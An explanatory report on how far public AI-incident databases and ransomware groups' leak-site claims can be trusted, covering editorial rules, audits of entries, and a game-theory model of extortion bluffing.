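# How reliable are public reports of AI incidents and misuse?

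## What is a public report of an AI incident, and what would make it reliable?

An AI incident is an event in which, by someone's account, an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributed to harm or near harm. Examples include a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a court brief citing cases that a chatbot invented. Since the late 2010s, several organisations have collected such events in public databases, hoping to do for AI what accident records did for aviation. Journalists and researchers now cite the counts as evidence of how much harm AI does. The people who run these databases seldom investigate the events themselves and rely on what others have published, so a listed case is only as reliable as the news story, lawsuit or company statement behind it.

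That is why the definition needs the words "by someone's account". The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm that implicates an AI system, and states that the database does not rule on every factual claim. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, says that it does not independently verify the information in its own collection, although its definition looks stricter. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system actually lead to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. In practice, both collections hold allegations, some of them well supported.

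Near harm is a chain of events that would readily have ended in harm if something outside the system had not interrupted it, as when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice. A hazard is a situation in which nothing has gone wrong yet but something plausibly could. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as opposed to a failure of the system. This difference affects what evidence is available, because operators often have logs of what a product did when it failed, while a criminal who misuses a product knows more about what happened than anyone else.

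A report is one source document about an event, such as a news article or a court filing. A record is a database's summary of that event, built from one or more reports. A single record may be based on thirty reports that all repeat the same press release.

### The main collections

The AI Incident Database belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit. Anyone may submit a report, and editors decide what becomes a record. According to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, its record numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. By the database's own count, its records draw on more than 5,000 reports. Booth (2026), in TIME magazine, called it a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, though its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, has contributed 902 of the incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous submitters together.

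AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became a public resource. Anyone can submit a report through its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check submissions against a user guide. An old, undated description quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* puts the repository at more than 1,000 entries, which is best read as a minimum. As the name implies, some entries are controversies rather than harms.

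The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. It had about 18,935 in mid-November, so it grew by some 630 entries in roughly three weeks. Software collects its cases from a commercial news aggregator, with no submissions from people, and large language models (AI systems that process and produce text) sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and other events. In many entries, nothing went wrong. For example, Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction and a German official's forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years are both listed as hazards. The total is therefore larger than the number of AI incidents.

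The MIT AI Incident Tracker, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 incidents, all taken from the AI Incident Database. It uses a language model to reclassify them by type of risk and severity of harm. A case that appears in both collections therefore has only one source.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes three kinds of reporting: mandatory, which the law requires of organisations; voluntary, which official guidelines invite; and citizen, in which the public, journalists and watchdog groups describe what they have seen or heard. The public databases rely mostly on citizen reporting, and nobody with inside knowledge of an incident has to report it to them.

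### The parts of a claim

Security news often contains sentences like this invented one: "hackers used AI to steal a million records from company X." The sentence makes at least six separate claims, and a reader would need different evidence to check each one.

The first is that the event happened, meaning that someone took data from X. Evidence for this could include X's server logs or a sample of the data that matches real customers. But a sample alone can mislead, because criminals resell old material. The records may come from a theft years earlier, or from a supplier, without any break-in at X.

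A report may also claim that the incident caused harm. Most definitions count theft of personal data as a harm in itself, but fraud against the customers or a shutdown at X would need separate evidence, such as bank records or the company's accounts. Databases can treat an alleged harm as an actual one. When parents in eight US states sued Google in late 2026, alleging that its Gemini tools damage children's education, the OECD's monitor listed the case as an incident, and the automated explanation cited "a concrete legal claim of harm". Even readers of the same documents disagree about how bad an event was. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.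 The sample is small, but the result gives little reason to treat a severity score as a measurement.

AI involvement is the claim that an AI system was used in, or took part in, the event. For company X, the best evidence would be the attackers' account history at an AI developer or files left on a machine they controlled, but X may have neither. A database record can easily omit doubts expressed in the original report. One OECD record from December 2026 refers to "an AI-assisted cyber attack" on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, although the explanation below it describes an article in which AI tools were only "likely" used.

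AI contribution is a stronger claim than involvement, because it means that the harm would have been absent, smaller or slower without the AI system. If the hackers broke in with a stolen password and asked a chatbot only to polish their ransom note, AI was involved but contributed almost nothing. Evidence of contribution has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to consider whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the system. In a South Korean case in the OECD's monitor, AI tools bypassed the masking on parole records and exposed the personal data of 507 people, according to the headline. But according to the summary, people also got past the masking by copying and pasting. If copying and pasting was enough, AI added little, and the failure was in how the ministry had masked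 its files.

The next thing to check is who did it. "Hackers" implies outsiders, but a disgruntled employee could have put the same data on the same forum, or X could have left a server open to anyone who looked. If a sentence names a particular gang or government, a boast from that group is not enough, and there must be evidence linking it to the tools or servers used in this attack.

Finally, a reliable report has to establish the scale of the incident. A million records may belong to a million people, or to 200,000 customers with five records each. To find out, somebody has to obtain the data, remove the duplicates and count the people.

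Small doubts about each claim add up. If each of the six claims is 90% likely to be true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that the whole sentence is true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

### Who makes the claims, and what they gain

These claims usually come from people with a stake in them. The table lists the main pressures on these people. Such pressures are a reason to look for a second source, but they don't prove that anyone has lied.

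| Who makes the claim | Reasons to overstate | Reasons to understate |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Compensation or insurance; a brilliant attacker is a better excuse than a weak password | Embarrassment, loss of customers, legal exposure |
| Attackers | Pressure on victims to pay; standing among other criminals | Fear of prosecution; a method that still works |
| AI developers | Proof that a model is powerful, or that the safety team is alert | Liability, regulation, reputation |
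| Security vendors | Demand for their products | Clients' confidentiality; secrecy about detection methods |
| Journalists | A stronger headline | Fear of libel suits; lack of access |
| Litigants | Damages, for the plaintiff | Avoiding damages, for the defendant |
| Regulators | A case for new powers or a larger budget | Their own failures of oversight; open investigations |

A source can have reasons to understate one fact and overstate another in the same statement. A company whose records are stolen benefits from reporting that few were taken, and also from giving the impression that the thieves had extraordinary AI. A reader who assumed that the company tends to understate would misjudge its claims about the AI.

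The pressure to stay silent about AI incidents is probably strongest inside companies. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, traces it to liability law. Anyone who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and a company that writes a frank account of how its product caused one may have to give that account to the other side's lawyers. The firms that understand a failure best therefore have good reason not to write it down. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, adds that governments find it politically easier to collect data on security weaknesses than data that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. If so, the public record should cover criminals' attacks more fully than products that hurt their own users. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of workshop slides from Carnegie Mellon University, includes one remedy, an anonymous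 channel through which engineers and whistleblowers could describe failures without fear of reprisal.

An overstated report can itself cause harm. Security companies publish threat reports, which describe attacks or misuse they say they have observed. Atherton's list of new incidents of mid-2026 includes an allegation that an AI-assisted threat report by the company Koi Security led to the blocking of MeetingTV's internet domains.

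Because sources' interests differ so much, it helps to grade each part of a claim by who supports it. A part is claimed if only an interested party asserts it, corroborated if an independent source supports it, and confirmed if the victim acknowledges it or an official finding establishes it. Suppose a company notifies its regulator of a data theft, an outside researcher counts the leaked rows, and a security vendor says the attackers used AI. The theft is then confirmed, the scale is corroborated, and the AI involvement is only claimed, however many newspapers repeat the vendor's statement. Even a confirmed report can mislead, because a victim can admit a breach and still slant the details. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a study of more than 750 of that database's incidents, concluded that uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable.

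### False inclusions and missed events

A database can contain false inclusions, which are events that did not happen or did not happen as described. It can also omit real events, called missed events. Its coverage is the share of real events that it lists.

The OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) is an unusually clear false inclusion. In December 2025 a small aircraft lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and an automatic system made by Garmin landed it safely, with no injuries. The monitor still labelled the landing an "AI incident", and its automated explanation extended the definition to cover harm "or its prevention", words that the OECD's own definition does not contain. The record drew on more than thirty articles. The language model identified the lack of harm for a few of them, but the monitor gives each event the label that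 most of its articles receive. The number of articles did not settle the facts either. Many described an incapacitated pilot, while the aviation site AVweb reported that the crew had chosen to let the system land the plane.

Missed events are harder to illustrate because they are not in the list, but a search sometimes finds a group of them. In 2026 Atherton noticed manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July came from that small country, some of them dating from the previous year. They had been missing because no editor had looked there. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns more generally that voluntary reporting leaves some sampling bias in the data.

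A database can have few false entries but miss most real incidents, or the reverse. In a hypothetical year with 1,000 real AI incidents, a strict database might list 100 events, of which 98 are real. Only 2% of its entries are false, but it covers just 9.8% of the incidents. A permissive database might list 1,200 events, of which 800 are real. It covers 80% of the incidents, but a third of its entries are false.

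The strict list suits a reporter who wants one sound example, but anyone using it to estimate how common AI incidents are would be off by a factor of ten. The permissive list gives a total fairly close to the truth, but only because 200 missing incidents partly offset its 400 false entries, which a reader couldn't tell from the total alone. Checking each entry would expose the false ones, but identifying the missing incidents requires evidence from outside the database.

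## What do incident databases check before they list a case?

Incident databases mostly check whether a published source describes an event that fits their definition, and seldom check whether the source is accurate. The difference is easiest to see in the AI Incident Database, because Atherton and McGregor explain its rules at length in Version 2 of their editorial guide, dated October 1, 2026.

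Suppose a Belgian newspaper reports that a fraudster phoned an accountant at a small firm, used AI to imitate the finance director's voice, and persuaded the accountant to transfer €200,000. The newspaper's only source for the claim that AI was used is the firm's owner. A reader sends the article to the database.

### From submission to record

The reader enters the article's web address, title, author, date and full text in an online form. An editor compares the text with the original page, then searches the database for the same event under other names and spellings. A second article about the Belgian fraud, or a later lawsuit or police statement, would go into the existing record.

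The editor creates a new record only if the article describes a specific event, identifies an AI system at least by type, and gives adequate evidence that the system helped cause the event and that the event did harm or nearly did. Here, the phone call is a specific event and the lost money is harm. The editor doesn't need to know which voice-cloning product the fraudster used, but the article has to establish that the fraudster used one. If the owner only suspects this, the editor should not write as though the newspaper had confirmed it.

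These questions normally exclude forecasts, laboratory demonstrations, benchmark errors and routine outages. They also normally exclude a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme if ordinary access controls failed and no AI system played a part. Some of the excluded material is recorded as "issues", a separate category for hazards that have not yet produced an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog of such submissions in the review queue two years after the database's launch.

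The question about cause is the hardest. The editor has to judge whether the event would have happened without the AI system, which is known as a but-for test. The system need not be the only cause, or even the main one. In the Belgian case, the editor can only guess. Fraudsters impersonated executives long before voice cloning existed, a talented mimic might have obtained the same €200,000, and neither the newspaper nor the editor has a recording of the call. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* concedes that the answer may be unattainable, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. In practice, the test removes stories in which AI is only part of the background, but it can't show how much AI contributed to the rest.

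Atherton and McGregor also rank the sources that can support a new record. Public primary documents come first: regulators' notices, court filings, recall reports, official investigations and company disclosures. Next is independent reporting with clear sourcing, followed by specialist or local outlets with facts nobody else has. Firsthand social media posts come last. An editor may use one if it is the only direct evidence and the editor can preserve or corroborate it. A post can therefore qualify without corroboration, even though an archived copy proves only that somebody wrote it.

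One adequate source is enough to list a case if it supports the date, the system, the mechanism and the harm. The source ranking does not make up for the lack of a second source, since it puts a company's own statement in the same class as an official investigation. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that institutions may protect themselves in such documents, and they consider a record strongest when it combines primary documents with journalism. Still, a security company's account of an attack that only its own staff observed could apparently support a record alone, even if nobody else had confirmed any part of it.

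Editors therefore use wording to show doubt. They write "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" for accusations and pending lawsuits. When a company admits an event, editors state the event as fact but stay cautious about disputed causes. They state a court's or regulator's finding directly, but still call wrongdoing alleged after a settlement without an admission. If people dispute whether a video is AI-generated, editors attribute the judgement to the person or organisation that reached it.

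The Belgian record might be titled "AI-Cloned Voice Reportedly Used to Defraud Belgian Firm of €200,000". That is properly cautious, but "reportedly" covers both the transfer, which the bank could quickly confirm, and the cloned voice, which perhaps nobody can confirm. An editor can add a note naming the source of the AI claim, but notes are optional. A count of the records also leaves out the uncertainty that "reportedly" expresses.

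The database's maintainers have been open about this. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) stated that the database "does not offer one canonical source of truth". Editors are never required to phone the company, ask the police or look at a log. As a result, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the data in this database and in the OECD's monitor contain no activity logs, no details of the system's set-up and no information about the tools it could use. An investigator would use these to establish what an AI system did.

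### When the story changes

Suppose that two weeks later the Belgian police arrest a former employee who did the impersonation without AI. Under the guide's sensible rule, editors should pause or revise a record when later reporting undermines a core premise, and they should not keep a confident claim about AI just because an earlier article contained it. If nothing supports AI involvement any longer, they may reclassify or remove the record.

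The rule works only if somebody notices the arrest, and Atherton and McGregor set no timetable for going back to old cases. Their priorities for audits are inconsistent names, duplicate entries for people and companies, weak dates, overconfident titles and outdated terms. An overconfident title is an error of fact, but the other items mainly affect how easily a user can find a record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a smaller collection of failures by AI agents, has a firmer routine. Its maintainers hold back a lead until they can retrieve a supporting source, and every week they review the registry for corrections and sources that are no longer available. They too warn that citing one of their records does not endorse everything in the source.

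Under the guide, editors take extra care with disputed deepfakes. A detection tool's result may not be enough to state that a video is AI-generated, and editors have to distinguish "AI-generated" from "digitally altered". Similarly, an account's language or political sympathies don't establish that a foreign government runs it. These rules require editors to read sources closely, which should catch many cases where a headline overstates the article.

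Editors may use AI tools for research, but they must open every source and check each quotation, date and link themselves. They must also search the database and its entity pages before concluding that an event is new. Atherton and McGregor name automation bias, trusting a machine's output without checking it, as a common failing in this work.

### Three other ways to build a list

AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database both use human reviewers and differ mainly in scope. AIAAIC's definition covers a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and AIAAIC also looks at job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. In September 2024 it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Human reviewers can recognise an obvious hoax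 or a story already submitted under another headline, but if they work from press coverage, they can't detect an error that the whole press shares. AIAAIC invites complaints on the cover page of its spreadsheet, so the Belgian firm could at least ask for a correction.

The OECD's monitor lists cases without human review. Its news supplier processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same happening into events, and passes on the events that concern AI. According to the OECD's September 2025 description, a small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest. The models then check the individual articles and discard an event if none of its articles qualifies. For each remaining event, another model writes a title and summary from three articles in prominent outlets. Software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the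 monitor, and a model determines whether the event is new.

About 1,000 AI-related events a day go through this process. The OECD gives two figures for how many are classified as incidents or hazards, around 10 a day and an average of 30 a day. The monitor's recent growth fits the higher figure.

Comparing articles can catch one careless report among several good ones, but not an error that they all share. The monitor also collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to be listed as separate events. The summary is written when the event is first listed, so news of the arrest two weeks later would probably never reach the original entry. The monitor might not list the arrest at all, because a fraud without AI is not an AI incident.

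The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies existing cases and adds none of its own. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method, which uses two requests to a language model for each incident. The model first summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns risk categories. In the second request, it rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to misclassifications. The tool also produces a confidence rating and a short justification, so a user can see why a case received its score.

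This catches inconsistent labelling and can flag a report too thin to classify, but it cannot detect a false report. The tests of the tracker weren't designed to do that either. For the ten-incident trial described earlier, the MIT AI Risk Initiative told its two human reviewers to use only the reports in the database and ignore anything else they knew. The trial therefore measured how closely a model's reading of an article matched a person's. If the Belgian article were in the sample, a model that rated it as a €200,000 loss from voice cloning would be scored as correct.

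### What audits of the entries found

Some entries in incident databases do not obviously belong there. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, looked at six AIAAIC entries from 2024 with a global scope and concluded that three might not qualify as incidents, depending on the definition. Two were about training models on other companies' material, and the third was about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-generated introductions. Six entries chosen by a filter are far too few to estimate an error rate, and AIAAIC openly collects controversies as well as incidents, so the three may still fit its scope.

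For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search found 12 matching entries for 2025. Six were individual cases, three were safety tests in which testers had drawn harmful answers from a chatbot, and three were composite accounts built on material such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. So half of the entries did not describe what happened to a particular person. Under the guide's Version 2, a test with no further consequences would normally count as an issue. The paper's authors include the database's founder and members of the MIT tracker team, so it is not an outside audit, but those ties also make them unlikely to have exaggerated the problem.

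CSET applies a stricter definition, which requires actual or potential harm that can be linked directly to the behaviour of an AI system. The AI Incident Database publishes CSET's classifications with a notice that not every incident in the database meets CSET's definition.

The collections also depend on very few people. In May 2024, when the AI Incident Database had 657 incidents, Agarwal and Nene found that seven submitter names accounted for about 70% of them. Atherton had submitted 149, or 23%, a share that has since grown to more than half. The seven names also included "Anonymous", with 96, and AIAAIC, another incident database, with 25, so the two databases are not fully independent. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database and found that a handful of people had sent hundreds of reports each,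 while most had sent one. The top submitters were current or former editors.

This may not hurt accuracy, because an editor who has handled hundreds of cases probably applies the rules more evenly than hundreds of first-time submitters would. But the list reflects which languages those few people read and what they search for, and the person who proposes a case may be close to the person who approves it. Agarwal and Nene could not measure the same thing for AIAAIC because its data have no field for the submitter.

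Since 2023, editors have tagged reports in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledges an incident, which is close to confirmation. Richards and colleagues also found such acknowledgments for only 48 of the 962 incidents, about 5%. The true share of confirmed cases is higher, because editors began tagging late and a court's finding doesn't count as a response. But a company can acknowledge an incident without agreeing that its AI caused it. Most incidents in the database have had no official investigation like those that follow a fatal crash.

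People who classify the same incident often disagree. CSET has two annotators classify each incident independently before peer review. According to *Lessons for Editors*, clearer definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because people's cultural and personal experience affects how they judge harm. In Mylius's spot-checks of the MIT tracker, a language model's severity score differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

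The later MIT trial tested eight models, with mixed results. The two human reviewers agreed moderately well on the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, at 0.56, which was higher than their agreement on severity. Four of the eight models agreed with the humans' joint verdict less often than chance would predict. After the team rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the level of human agreement on all five classifications. However, the team developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to others. Over three runs on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

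Whether two records are duplicates depends partly on what counts as one event. The AI Incident Database has a single record for a US government investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. But Atherton and McGregor allow separate records for a disinformation campaign and a notable episode within it, and the same article can support both. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that the number of records is not a count of harmful events.

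Anyone who combines databases has to deal with duplicates on a larger scale. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, pools records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. It joins records that share an article or an identifier, then uses a language model to divide the remaining clusters into separate incidents. The model is instructed to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge would erase an incident rather than leave a duplicate. This is defensible, but it raises the total. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) presents software that matches each new report to existing incidents before an editor creates a second record.

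All these audits test whether entries fit a definition and whether readers agree about them. A false but clearly written newspaper story would pass every audit, so the results can't be used to estimate how many listed events never happened.

### Why list unverified cases at all?

The best argument for inclusive listing is speed. A regulator's finding may take years, and by then the same product may have hurt many more people. Even light checks cause delay. In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) found that most full reports in the database's review queue were one to two weeks old, and students who had used the database in class wanted faster reviews. Requiring a public acknowledgement from the company responsible would also have excluded all but about one in twenty of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied.

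Requiring official confirmation would also exclude complaints against officials. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. The government eventually resigned over the scandal, but while the accusations were being made, the official position was that the families had committed fraud. A database that required the state to confirm the harm would have left out the families' complaints during that time. *Lessons for Editors* adds that aviation and cybersecurity built useful reporting systems despite similar uncertainty. The comparison is a little generous, since aviation has professional investigators who later establish what happened, and AI mostly does not.

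Inclusive listing becomes a problem when people treat "listed" as "verified", which happens gradually. The MIT AI Risk Initiative credits the AI Incident Database's maintainers with ensuring the quality of its tracker's data, but those maintainers say they do not adjudicate every claim. The tracker's results have appeared in TIME magazine and in the 2026 *World Disasters Report*. Each party has described its own part honestly, yet a reader of those publications could easily believe that somebody had checked the facts. Similarly, *Whose Risks Count?* screens OECD events for actual harm and a real AI role only if no human-edited record covers them, so it apparently treats a record in an edited database as a substitute for that check.

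Careful researchers can make the same mistake in their calculations. Mengesha and colleagues call incident databases a "hard lower bound" on harm, arguing that the true amount can't be smaller than the recorded amount. That is true only if every recorded harm happened and none was counted twice. They estimated that there were between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, based on 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025. The six individual cases among those entries probably account for very little of that range, and the users in the three safety tests were testers.

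## How often do extortion groups tell the truth about whom they have breached?

Audits of AI incident databases have not tested whether the listed events happened. Researchers have come closer to such a test with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. Ransomware groups publicly name their victims, while police forces, response firms and the victims themselves hold separate records of some of the same attacks. Comparing the groups' claims with these records gives some idea of how far to trust a criminal, self-interested source.

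### How a leak site works

Early ransomware groups only locked files, so a victim with good backups could ignore the ransom demand. In November 2019 a group called Maze began copying files as well and threatening to publish them. Maze used a leak site, a web page where an extortion group lists organisations it says it has breached, to name victims who refused to pay. Other groups soon adopted this scheme, called double extortion.

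In the usual sequence, described by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues in *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, attackers steal data, encrypt the originals and open negotiations. If the talks fail, they name the victim on their leak site and, after a delay, publish the data. In July 2026, for example, the group Everest demanded $12.3 million from the Swiss train maker Stadler Rail and leaked 201 gigabytes of its data after the company refused, according to Coker (2026), in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*.

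Extortion groups often name a victim before publishing any data, and sometimes they never publish any. Meurs and colleagues studied 12,250 victims whom 134 groups had named by March 2024. They note that attackers had not always taken data from the organisations they listed. For 49.8% of the victims, the dataset did not show whether the group had published anything.

Extortion groups have several reasons to lie. A victim will pay more if it believes that its customers' records are about to appear online, so a group that only encrypted the files may claim that it also stole them, and a group that did steal files may exaggerate how many. A long list of victims also makes a group look competent to future victims and other criminals. A group can easily lengthen its list by reposting data from an old leak, since few outsiders can tell when the files left the victim's network.

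Extortion groups also have an incentive to tell the truth, because a threat to publish works only if victims believe it. A group that repeatedly fails to produce the data it claims to have gives its next victim a reason to refuse to pay.

### When a bluff pays

Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, used game theory to work out when a false claim of theft is profitable. In their model, attackers have encrypted a victim's files and tried to copy them, succeeding with probability α. The attackers know whether they succeeded, but the victim knows only α. The attackers then set a ransom and decide whether to send a signal that they have the data, such as a list of files or a few samples. Sending the signal takes time and effort, and faking it takes more.

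The victim compares two losses. Refusing to pay costs V, the expense of recovering without the key, plus T, the damage to its reputation, if the attackers really have data to publish. Paying costs the ransom plus L, which covers legal fees and other burdens of paying. If the victim thinks theft has probability μ, the most it will pay is

V + μT − L.

A signal can therefore raise the ransom only by raising μ. In one of the paper's examples, α is 0.6, V is 20, and T and L are both 10. A victim certain of the theft will pay up to 20, one certain that there was no theft will pay up to 10, and one who cannot tell will pay up to 16.

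If faking the signal costs more than 10 and real proof costs less than 10, a bluffer would spend more on the fake than it would gain in extra ransom. Only real thieves then send a signal, so the victim can believe it. If faking costs less than 6, groups will claim theft whether or not it happened, because even a sceptical victim pays 16 instead of 10. The bluffers gain at the expense of the real thieves, who could have charged 20 if nobody lied.

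If faking proof costs between 6 and 10 and real proof costs little, neither pattern is stable. Bluffing is profitable while victims believe every claim, but not once they account for bluffers. In other outcomes, nobody signals because even real proof costs more than it brings in. The model has five possible equilibria, some of which differ only in whether the victim pays.

Meurs and colleagues judged that both kinds of signal cost little compared with the other sums, so they expect groups to claim theft whether or not it is true. This prediction is based on incentives and rough values, and it does not measure how often groups lie. One of those values, 0.6 for α, is a compromise. The researchers examined 452 real attacks and believed that attackers had taken data in 49.6% of them, but could not tell in the rest, while one industry estimate was around 80%.

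The model also implies that when bluffing is the norm, a claim of theft is no evidence either way, so it shouldn't change the victim's estimate of whether data was stolen. In the example, the chance of theft stays at 60%, so the victim would be wrong to dismiss the claim as a lie. But a group that stays silent when it could easily claim a theft probably has nothing. Proof is stronger the harder it would be for a bluffer to produce. A picture of the victim's folders is weak proof, since an intruder can copy the folder names without taking the files.

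Making lies more expensive can help the criminals. In another of the paper's examples, raising the cost of a fake signal from 2.5 to 7.5 increases the attackers' expected profit from 3.95 to 4.95, because bluffers drop out, victims start to believe the remaining claims, and real thieves can charge more.

The model doesn't explain why a group would claim a victim it never breached. An organisation whose computers work and whose logs show no intruder has nothing to recover and little reason to believe in a theft, so by the formula it would pay nothing. The group would have to profit some other way, most likely through its reputation. The researchers quote a response firm that found no forensic evidence of theft but noted that the group was "well known for exfiltrating data". If victims can be persuaded by a group's reputation when evidence is missing, adding invented victims to its list could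 raise the ransoms in later, real attacks.

### How many claims do victims confirm?

Comparitech, a website that reviews security products, keeps a running count of attacks that groups claim or victims disclose. Its *Ransomware roundup* (2026) for 2025 counted 7,419 attacks, of which the targets had confirmed 1,173. The *Ransomware roundup* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 counted 2,200 attacks, of which the targets had confirmed 193. Coker reported the most recent figures, for the third quarter, on October 9, 2026.

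| Period | Attacks counted | Confirmed by the target | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5,631 | 1,533 | 27.2% |
| 2025 | 7,419 | 1,173 | 15.8% |
| January to March 2026 | 2,200 | 193 | 8.8% |
| July to September 2026 | 2,627 | 247 | 9.4% |

Comparitech calls an attack confirmed if the target publicly discloses a ransomware attack, or acknowledges a cyberattack that coincides with a group's claim. If the target says nothing, the attack stays unconfirmed, whether the group lied or the target preferred to keep quiet. Comparitech's figures therefore don't show that groups are truthful about one time in six, or that they are becoming less honest.

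Many victims keep quiet, and those who pay apparently seldom announce it. Comparitech knew of only six confirmed ransom payments in 2025, compared with 122 companies that said they had refused to pay. Yet it also cites a survey by the security company Sophos in which nearly half of companies paid.

The share of attacks that are confirmed also varies greatly by type of victim. In 2025 it was 52% for government bodies, 37% for educational institutions, 30% for healthcare providers and 12% for businesses. The fourfold gap between government bodies and businesses probably reflects differences in what victims disclose more than differences in how honest the groups are. A town hall has to tell residents why its services are down, while a private manufacturer may be able to say nothing. US organisations must report data breaches above certain thresholds to state officials, but some countries have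 no such law.

Delays in confirming attacks explain at least part of the apparent decline. Comparitech notes that many confirmations come months after an attack, and some come years later. In January 2026, Portland Public Schools was notifying people about a February 2025 breach. American Lending Center's notifications about a July 2025 breach were among those reported in May 2026. Comparitech published its third-quarter figures on October 7, at most 14 weeks after the attacks, so many victims had had little time to come forward. The 2024 figure is higher partly because victims had at least an extra year to do so, and comparing it with a recent quarter's figure is therefore weak evidence about the groups' honesty.

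The confirmed attacks also include some that no group had claimed, so they cannot show whether groups tell the truth. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2026) for January lists 711 attacks, 50 of them confirmed. The attackers were unknown in at least 11 of the 50, including those on the city of Midway in Florida, Winona County in Minnesota and the Belgian hospital AZ Monica. Without those 11, at most 39 of 700 claims were confirmed, or 5.6%, compared with 7.0% for the full list.

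Press coverage can blur these distinctions. Coker described all 2,627 attacks in the third quarter as claimed by ransomware groups, although Comparitech's earlier totals also included attacks that no group had claimed. Coker also suggested that AI might explain the 27% rise from the second quarter. But the count consists mostly of unconfirmed claims, so it can't establish how much attacks increased or why.

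### Checking the claims against police files

A better test uses records that victims never made public. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) combined three sources on attacks on Dutch organisations from 2019 to 2022: reports to the Dutch police, the case files of one incident response firm (a company that victims hire to contain an attack and restore their systems), and a set of leak-site entries from ecrime.ch, which monitors such sites. The researchers looked for the same victim in different sources by comparing names, company sizes and the timing of the attacks.

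The study was meant to estimate how many attacks all three sources had missed, but the overlap between them also shows how many leak-site entries had independent support. The figures below come from adding up its table of overlaps.

| Size of the listed organisation | Leak-site entries | Also in police or response-firm records | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (251 or more employees) | 19 | 11 | 58% |
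| Medium (51 to 250) | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| Small (1 to 50) | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| All | 63 | 33 | 52% |

About half of the entries therefore had support from a source that the extortion group did not control. The study's text gives 61 leak-site entries instead of 63, but this hardly matters, because the overall share would be between 51% and 54% whichever two entries are surplus. The small number of entries matters more, because the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 64% if these 63 entries were a random sample.

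The share is more than three times Comparitech's figure for 2025. The two figures cover different countries and years, but the gap is consistent with many victims telling the police or a hired firm about attacks they never announce.

The other 30 entries may still be true. An entry could lack a match because the victim never called the police and used a different response firm or none. The researchers also removed attempted attacks from the police data, and a group might list a company after a failed attempt. A group may also list a brand or parent company while the police file names a subsidiary. The study describes its response firm as handling about 54% of Dutch ransomware cases, but the firm appears in only 55 of the 477 attacks in the table, so that figure probably refers only to cases that went to response firms.

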